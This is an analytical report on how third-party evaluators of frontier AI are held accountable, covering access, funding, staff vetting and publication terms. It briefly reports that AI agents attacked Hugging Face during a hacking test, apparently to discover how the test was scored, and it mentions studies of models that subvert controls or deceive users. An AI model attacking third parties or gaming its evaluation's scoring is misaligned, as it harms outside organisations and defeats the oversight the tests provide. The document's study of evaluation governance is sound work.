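# Accountability of third-party evaluators of frontier AI to the public and to expert peers

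## What third-party evaluators do and what accountability means

A third-party evaluator of frontier AI is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Evaluators' findings help a developer decide whether to release a model and with what protections. They also give everyone else some evidence that does not come only from the developer. There is much less agreement about who checks the evaluators.

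Outside testing developed as a supplement to developers' own testing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said that, in the usual practice, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said her company drew on red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for new risks and weak points; assessments by subject specialists, including government AI safety institutes; and independent research. She added that the number of evaluators was growing, but the field had no clear framework for deciding which to trust on which subjects.

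### What evaluators produce, and who they are

A capability test measures what a model can do, usually in a field where skill is dangerous. SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biology, ran one on OpenAI's Astra model shortly before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A safeguard test checks how well a developer's protections work, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. The evaluator might ask for help breaking into a company's network, get a refusal, and then disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking pieces to see whether the model still refuses.

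Reviews of safety practice look at the company as well as the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's own evaluations and risk reports. Incident investigations begin after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

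Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testing a model in isolation cannot settle whether a company's safety claims are true, because risk also comes from computing hardware and from how the company makes decisions. They use "auditing" to mean verifying a developer's claims with deep access to non-public information, and they sort audits into four levels of assurance. They think the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company supplies.

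Many of the familiar evaluators are small nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Transluce. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, also began as one. Commercial firms have started to enter the field, and Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture for its first embedded team. An embedded team works inside the developer with access to internal systems, documents or employees. Governments also run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Unlike the nonprofits and consultancies, these institutes already answer to a minister through a chain of command.

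The evaluators' position shifted in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access that Nolan (2026) describes as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that a team with employee-like access would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An embedded evaluator sees far more than the readers of its reports, so those readers have to take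 more on trust.

### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" loosely, often to mean openness or good conduct in general. In 2007, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, proposed a narrower meaning that lets an observer check whether accountability exists in a given case. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor owes an account. The forum may be a minister, a court, a professional association or a journalist.

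The relationship has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct and, particularly after a failure, explains and justifies it. The actor must have a formal or informal obligation to do this and must address a specific forum, so voluntary publicity does not count. Next, the forum can ask questions and challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

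Scholars have disputed whether that last element belongs in the definition, since reporting and debate are arguably enough. Bovens includes it because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever uses, separates being answerable from merely handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it also covers rewards, damage to a reputation, and enforcement by somebody else. For example, an ombudsman or an audit office can usually expose waste but not stop it, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

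In this relation, an evaluator acts as a forum, or on behalf of one, when it questions a developer about a model, and it is the actor when it has to defend its own test. The September pledges mostly concern the first role, while accountability of evaluators concerns the second.

Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, objects that Bovens's talk of actors and forums renames an older idea and blurs it. On the classic account, a principal, such as the voters, delegates some decision-making power to an agent, such as a government, and keeps the right to demand explanations and to reward or punish. The public never delegated anything to METR or SecureBio, so on this account the obvious principal is whoever engages or pays them. Bovens's wording is more useful for asking whether evaluators owe an account to people who never hired them, because he expressly allows for forums that are not principals,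 such as courts and professional associations.

Lindberg's complaint still has some force, though. He classes public shame and economic pressure as ways of limiting power that are separate from accountability, whereas Bovens counts bad publicity among the possible consequences. This difference matters a good deal when the forum is the general public, which has little else to threaten with.

### One evaluation, step by step

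SecureBio's test of Astra shows how far an evaluation can get through Bovens's stages of accountability. OpenAI agreed to five business days for the test. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received only four days. It reported this in a public disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest.

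The first stage is largely present, since SecureBio gave an account of how it had worked, although only its own decision to adopt the standard obliged it to. The second stage is partly present. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so any reader can see that four business days is well short of that. But no outsider has a right to question SecureBio and get an answer.

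The accountability relation fails at the third stage. A reader who concluded that SecureBio should have turned the job down, or that its findings went further than four days of work could support, could say so in public. (NPR reports no such complaint.) But no body could require SecureBio to repeat the work or withdraw the report, or bar it from the next assignment. OpenAI can decline to invite SecureBio back, but that gives leverage to the company whose model was being tested.

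If the test had missed something, it would also be hard to know whom to blame, because OpenAI controlled the time and SecureBio decided what to leave out. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a result. Lindberg adds that it only makes sense to demand an account from someone who had discretion. So the more of an evaluation's terms a developer dictates, the less anyone can fairly blame the evaluator for.

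### Independence and transparency are different things

Independence is freedom from influence by the developer under assessment. Brundage and colleagues would protect it through mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. These measures reduce the developer's influence over the evaluator, but they do not by themselves make the evaluator answerable to anyone else. For example, a group would be fully independent, but neither transparent nor accountable, if it had its own endowment, accepted nothing from developers, tested publicly available models and kept its results to itself.

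Accountability can also exist alone. A consultancy that tests a model under a confidential contract has to explain its work to the developer, which can question it, reject it and hire another firm next time. This arrangement meets every element of Bovens's definition, but the forum is the company being assessed, and the public sees none of it. Parts of this arrangement are common. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers grant access to non-public information, they typically do so through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

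METR's disclosures, quoted by NPR, are the nearest real case of transparency without the other two. METR told readers of one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power gave it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR also says that it takes no other payment from the companies and keeps control of its methods, so the companies hardly control it. Still, a reader who finds those ties too close can do nothing about them except trust the report less. Bovens argues more generally that openness gives forums the information they need but does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise anything.

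Brundage and colleagues add that publication has limits, since many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They therefore want an "auditor of auditors", a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation (its formal recognition as competent). This proposal concerns accountability in Bovens's sense, and their safeguards for independence would not replace it.

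### Professional and political accountability

Forums differ in what they expect. *Accountability in the Public Sector* (Romzek and Dubnick, 1987) distinguishes four types of accountability that public agencies face: bureaucratic, legal, professional and political. *Accountability* (Imperial), a set of university lecture notes, classifies these types by whether control comes from inside or outside the organisation and by how tight it is. Bureaucratic accountability is tight control from inside, by a superior over a subordinate. Legal accountability is tight control from outside, through laws or contracts backed by formal sanctions.

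The two looser types of accountability matter most for evaluators. Under professional accountability, lay managers defer to experts, who accept that they must answer for their work but insist on the freedom to do it properly. Under political accountability, the relationship is that of a representative to constituents, who want responsiveness.

Romzek and Dubnick developed the distinction to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed seven crew members. They argue that NASA's pursuit of political and bureaucratic accountability distracted it from the professional standards that had been its strength in the 1960s, and that the reforms after the accident pushed the agency further in the same direction. One case interpreted through one theory cannot show that outside accountability generally makes organisations less safe, but it is a reason not to assume that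 adding another forum has no downside.

Peers and politicians can also reach opposite verdicts on the same person. In *Living Accountability*, Romzek (2015) recalls a city administrator who received an award from a regional association of public administrators at lunch and lost his job at the city commission's meeting that evening.

An evaluator's peers are people with enough expertise to judge whether an evaluation was done well. They would ask whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model could do, and whether the result holds outside the test. They would not always agree, because the science is young. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Members of the public are more likely to ask whether anyone tested for the harm that worries them, who paid, and what the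 developer changed afterwards. Machine learning experts have no special authority on those questions, though a lay forum could not improve a test by overruling specialists on how to run it.

### The possible forums

Bovens calls the resulting difficulty the problem of many eyes. An actor faces several forums, each of which wants different information and applies different criteria. The table describes the position of five possible forums for an evaluator in autumn 2026. Some entries, especially those for funders, are inferences from how the field works. The government's powers look limited because, according to NPR, no law requires third-party evaluation and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Of the five, the developer has the fullest view of an evaluator, the most direct means of punishing it, and the most to gain from a favourable result.

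| Forum | What it can see | What it can judge | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The evaluator's findings, and its own internal test results to compare them with | Technical quality and factual errors, but as an interested party | Limit time and access, influence scope and publication, choose another evaluator |
| Funder | Budgets, plans and whatever the evaluator reports to it | Whether the money served its purpose; technical quality only with expert help | Attach conditions to grants, or end them |
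| Government | Published reports; confidential ones where a company shares them or a law requires it | Compliance with rules where rules exist; technical quality where it employs specialists | Direct its own institutes; over private evaluators, little without new legislation |
| Peers | Published methods, results and disclosures, rarely the confidential material | Whether the evaluator did the work well and whether the conclusions follow | Criticise, try to replicate, damage or build a reputation |
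| Public | Published summaries, often without the confidential parts, and press reports | Whether the evaluation addressed its concerns, and whether disclosed ties look acceptable | Withhold trust, create publicity, press elected representatives to act |

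## How access, payment and staff approval tie evaluators to developers

A developer can gain influence over an evaluator without asking for a favourable result. It decides which evaluators to invite, what they may examine, which of their staff may enter the building and how long they may stay, usually for ordinary business reasons. An evaluator that wants the work to go ahead, and hopes to be invited back for the next model, has to keep the developer willing to cooperate throughout.

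Evaluators need this goodwill because they cannot reach the most informative material on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's evaluations since 2023. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic models are labelled "Partnership". Those labelled "No company involvement" are for DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can run the models. An outsider can test a released OpenAI model as a paying customer, but needs an invitation to get access to unreleased versions, training records and internal safety documents.

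### Selection: Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's promise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will lead the work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Faculty's staff will test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic promised them access "comparable to an employee's", so that they can observe models during training and talk to the people who build them. It said the exact arrangements were still being worked out.

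Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, which it justified by the importance and urgency of the work. The two companies were also already business partners, having announced a joint group in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's model, Claude. Each now expects to invest at least $1 billion in the evaluation effort over five years. Anthropic presented Accenture's experience of deploying AI in businesses as a qualification for the job.

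On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. The Straits Times quotes their minimum conditions: an evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

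Accenture appears to meet the conditions on ownership and payment, since it is a separate listed company and neither news report describes a fee that varies with results. The condition about other business is much harder to meet, because a consultancy that earns money by helping clients adopt Claude has an interest in those clients trusting Claude. Accenture could reply that this income is small compared with its total revenue. Whether it meets the condition would then depend on what the signatories meant by "significant".

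Accenture's size may even help it stay independent, since it could survive losing Anthropic as a client. The deal is also non-exclusive. Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on developers as a group, because a reputation for being difficult to work with could lose it several contracts at once.

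A flat fee would satisfy the letter's condition on payment even if the developer could drop the evaluator after a bad report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in October that financial independence takes more than going unpaid, because an auditor still has to ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after publishing something unflattering.

### Contract and scope: OpenAI's four assessors

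Once a developer has chosen an evaluator, their contract sets what the evaluator gives up in return for access. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post METR published.

The developer also influences what evaluators test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. OpenAI had earlier described its work with independent labs as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. The two positions are compatible, since an evaluator can be completely free to choose its methods even when someone else picks the subject.

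OpenAI put its approach into practice in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated the 16th, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce details its own conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table shows how much the arrangements differ.

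| Assessor | Length and subject | Access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff for four months; whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods | Speaks only with employees whom OpenAI authorises, but may suggest others |
| METR | Two planned assessments, one of misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and one of its monitoring | Versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Sets its own priorities within the run; accepts no payment |
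| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs; OpenAI approves staff |
| Goodfire | Embedded researchers who monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and also publishes findings |

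METR's scope is narrower than it wanted. In October METR proposed a method for assessing alignment in which outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) METR can look for whatever it likes inside the chosen training run. But if it finds nothing alarming there, a casual reader may easily conclude that OpenAI's other runs are safe too, which the result will not show.

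The primary audience for Goodfire's work, by contrast, is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire's help with debugging may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its forum, in Bovens's terms, is the company whose models it examines. The public receives whatever findings Goodfire later publishes.

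### Staff, access and conversations

OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who will work on site, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would vet visitors who handle its unreleased models. However, "conflict of interest" can be read broadly, and an evaluator might avoid proposing an employee who had publicly attacked the company, in which case OpenAI would never have to refuse anyone. Nobody has reported that Transluce did this, and an outsider would have trouble detecting it.

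Developers can also limit what approved staff may see. Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article, Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo will struggle to enforce it, since it cannot judge whether a document contains trade secrets without seeing it.

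Limited time on site can restrict an evaluation as much as a formal refusal. When three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first gave them two days in its offices and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they warned that such agents have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

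The rules on talking to employees drew some of the sharpest criticism. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story from NPR. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in the story that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

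Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". An outsider who has read every document on an agreed list may still not know what the list left out. An employee who thinks management has overlooked a danger is most likely to know, but is probably also the least likely to mention it once company representatives join the interview.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, which gave employees a particular reason for caution. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed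 Balesni and Korbak's account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

Both accounts could be partly true, because telling an evaluator something can itself break a rule on sensitive information. The public statements in CNBC's article do not show what the employees passed on or whether the company's policy allowed it. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He has a grievance against OpenAI, and his account is not a survey of its staff. Still, people can conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky without knowing who is right about the dismissals.

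### Disputes and renewal

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which it can also approach directly. This is an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee is independent of management and will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, so this route may have some value. But every step is within OpenAI or its parent foundation, and no outside arbitrator can order the company to give Transluce access to a file.

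The alternative is to complain in public. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the pilot. By early December Apollo seemed to be using this right. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive answer. The article is short and second-hand, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Apollo was free to object but could not make OpenAI widen the assignment.

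An evaluator that hopes to have its access renewed has a reason to soften its objections. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with an assessment in early 2027 that has broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. Starting with a pilot is a sensible way to build trust between two organisations, but it also means that a hostile report would put the later assessment at risk, even if nobody at OpenAI ever said so.

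Some evidence suggests that criticizing a developer does not automatically end an evaluator's relationship with it. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They reported flaws in October, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI still chose METR again in November. But OpenAI had an obvious use for those findings, which it said had helped strengthen its safeguards. An evaluator that concluded the company should hold back a profitable model would test its goodwill much more.

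### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that the access in its pilot is not comparable. This is strong evidence, because Transluce has an incentive to speak well of the arrangement. Korbak argues that embedded auditing only works when auditors have the same level of access as employees, and not when a company hires them for a specific job. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

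Before it signed the agreement, Apollo Research made the technical case for broad access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst failures may happen while the developer is using the model internally. It also argued that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. On this view, an evaluator has to be able to follow a problem wherever it leads, through code, training records and the staff responsible. Apollo's pilot covers training and internal use, but only for the claims, models and periods in the agreement.

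OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

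Ahmad's argument has some merit, because an evaluator with good access to the evidence on one important claim may well learn more than one with staff-level access and no particular question. But Altman promised something broader, and the critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered it. Mowshowitz's view is similar to the critics' but less hostile. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily brought in credible groups, and he hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access. He is bothered, however, that OpenAI presented the pilot as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* is more sceptical that the pilot was voluntary, and attributes it to political pressure.

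The two developers' arrangements have opposite weaknesses. Anthropic has promised Accenture access close to an employee's, but it pays Accenture and does other business with it. Transluce and METR accept no fee from OpenAI, but they get less access than Altman promised. The comparison relies on an announcement for Anthropic, which was still working out the details in September, whereas Transluce has published its terms.

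### Why developers limit access

Developers have legitimate reasons for many of these restrictions. Unreleased models and their code are valuable to competitors and hostile states, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. According to CNA, AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable when evaluators are supposed to work for several competing developers, because they cannot forget how one company trains its models when they move to the next.

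Evaluations also take up the developer's staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, explain unfamiliar systems, supervise visitors and answer questions, often while preparing the next release. A longer evaluation lets outsiders design their own tests, fix mistakes and repeat experiments, but it takes more staff time and may delay a launch.

Some restrictions address these concerns without giving the developer much control over the findings. During their summer review, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These rules make it hard to take secrets away, though an escort may also discourage frank conversation. OpenAI's conditions for the November pilot include disclosure of conflicts of interest, as well as cooling-off periods that affect what an evaluator's staff do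 after they leave.

Security is a weaker argument for letting the developer choose whom evaluators may interview. An evaluator who has passed a security check and signed a confidentiality agreement poses much the same risk of a leak whether or not the employee being interviewed is on the approved list. A company might still fear that an employee from an unrelated team will disclose something outside the agreed scope. That is a reason to limit the subjects discussed, and perhaps to log meetings, but hardly a reason for the company to choose who speaks. If developers want outsiders to accept their refusals as security decisions, someone other than the developer will have to check a sample of them.

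### Who pays, and to whom the evaluator then answers

When the developer pays, the evaluator has to satisfy the organisation it is assessing. Direct payment is quick, which is why Anthropic used it, and can support far larger teams than nonprofits have so far managed. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. He wants government oversight to prevent this.

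A developer's funding can also come with an obligation to keep it secret, as an earlier case shows. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch disclosed this only in December, around the time that OpenAI announced a striking score on the problems for its o3 model. Epoch staff later explained that their contract had prevented them from disclosing the funding sooner, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material it could access.

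Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch had accepted a contract that barred it from disclosing OpenAI's funding, which its contributors and readers needed to know about. Epoch acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, and the set that Epoch held back offered a way to check. But it damaged trust, because readers had thought the test was independent and learned about the funding only after the score was public.

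Evaluators funded by philanthropy do not need fees from developers. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It says it also refuses money from AI companies' executives. Its donors can ask how it spent their money and can stop giving. They may have strong opinions about AI, and a donor who thinks the technology is very dangerous might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

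An evaluator that refuses all payment may still accept help in kind, such as the free computing power METR uses. OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. These contributions don't pay salaries, but an evaluator that had to buy the same computing power could run fewer tests. If the developer withdrew the help, the evaluator could keep its staff and still lose much of its ability to do the work.

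Donor-funded evaluators are also small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion over five years. That is about $400 million a year, more than five times what METR raised in its record half-year. If embedded evaluation becomes routine at every frontier developer, donors are unlikely to pay for all of it.

Anthropic says that evaluators' funding should in the long term come from "pooled or government sources". Developers would pay into a pooled fund, which would pay the evaluators, so a developer could no longer punish a critical report by withholding future payment. The fund would also have to choose the evaluator for each developer. If developers could still choose their own, evaluators would keep competing to please them.

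Evaluators would answer to the fund's board, so its membership would matter a great deal. A board of developers' representatives would protect an evaluator from any single company but leave it dependent on the industry's approval. A board of outsiders would need enough technical knowledge to tell careful work from poor work, and a way to replace members who judged badly. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. A single fund with the power to decide who works could concentrate control in that way.

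Government funding would make other evaluators answer to ministers, as the state institutes already do. They would be more directly accountable to the public than under any of the private arrangements, but also more exposed to changes in government policy. President Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, and an evaluator that depended on his administration's budget could expect little support for confronting a developer.

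Public funding does not secure access either, because an evaluator without a legal right of access still needs an invitation from the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute is funded by the state and charges developers no fee. Yet according to ITPro, Anthropic reportedly withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

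## What evaluators may publish and what the public can learn from it

Most people outside the AI industry learn about an evaluation only from the evaluator's published report, so any questions or criticisms they have must start from it. The developer has usually read the report before publication and may have taken things out.

### From draft to publication

In September 2026 OpenAI said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and leave assessors in control of their findings, according to Reuters. The principles OpenAI published that month rely on two definitions, which Constantin sets out. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence, and it should specify the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company adequately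 manages the risks of an activity, and it must state what remains uncertain.

These definitions help readers because a test result means little until they know which claim it bears on. In separate advice on outside evaluations, OpenAI wrote that the most useful reports state that claim explicitly. Readers can then see whether an evaluator has drawn a broad conclusion from a narrow test.

After the tests, the evaluator drafts a report and sends the developer an advance copy. The evaluator decides what it includes, and the developer can point out errors or argue about the wording. Reuters found that METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had left out nothing important to their conclusions.

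Under OpenAI's principles, the developer also gets time to fix a fault before the public hears about it. This makes sense if publication would show attackers how to exploit the fault. Researchers who find security flaws in ordinary software also give companies time to fix them, but they usually set a deadline and publish when it passes, even if the company hasn't fixed the flaw. Without a deadline, the public has to wait longer to learn about a fault when the company is slow to fix it.

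Next, the developer marks passages it wants redacted. OpenAI and Transluce both call this a "request", which suggests that the evaluator may refuse. But Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, which leaves the final decision on that information to the developer. If OpenAI and Transluce disagree, Transluce can escalate the dispute as far as the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but not to anyone outside OpenAI.

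The evaluator then releases the report, unless the developer has kept a right to approve the whole text, as OpenAI did for METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. This right is much stronger than a right to redact, which requires the developer to identify specific information and give some reason for protecting it. A developer with approval rights can delay a report because it dislikes the headline.

### The October negotiations over editorial control

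In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, according to one person.

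The sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies partly support their account. Anthropic said the description did not fit *all* of its discussions. It said its previous evaluators controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company.

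OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic's rule requiring new evaluators to get its approval before publishing has a sensible purpose, since a firm that has never worked with a frontier developer may not realise which details would help a competitor. A right to redact secrets would serve that purpose without giving Anthropic control over the rest of the report. The rule also applies to the firms in the weakest position to resist it. If Anthropic counts Accenture's Faculty as a new firm, the evaluator with the closest access to Anthropic would need its approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and Faculty were still working out how Faculty would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner,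 told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report.

The developers worried most about trade secrets. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at the same time. The second measure would also make it harder for evaluators to publish comparisons of developers, which the public might find more useful than a report on one company.

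A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training may be both a valuable secret and the reason the model learned to deceive its users. An evaluator could then report the deception but not its cause, and readers could not judge whether the company's next model is likely to have the same problem.

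### What Transluce and Apollo can publish

OpenAI's November pilots turned the general promises into contract terms. Transluce has published its terms, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's. The table compares both sets of terms with the review of OpenAI's monitoring system that METR and Redwood did in July and August, as The Straits Times describes it.

| Term | Transluce | Apollo Research | METR and Redwood, summer review |
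|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A report under Transluce's editorial control | Two reports with methods, conclusions, limitations and questions Apollo could not assess | A broad summary |
| What OpenAI can seek to redact | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Sensitive information |
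| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | It cannot disclose them independently |
| Other limits | No results about internal-only models | Nothing based on employee discussions without OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | None reported |
| Who gets the full text | The Safety and Security Committee | The terms Mowshowitz quotes name nobody | OpenAI, which received 61 pages |

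Apollo has better redaction terms than Transluce. Its agreement rules out the worst reason for removing a passage, and Apollo can tell readers when redactions leave them unable to judge a conclusion for themselves. Transluce's terms let OpenAI redact "non-public information", which could include almost everything an embedded team sees, though OpenAI may well use this right sparingly.

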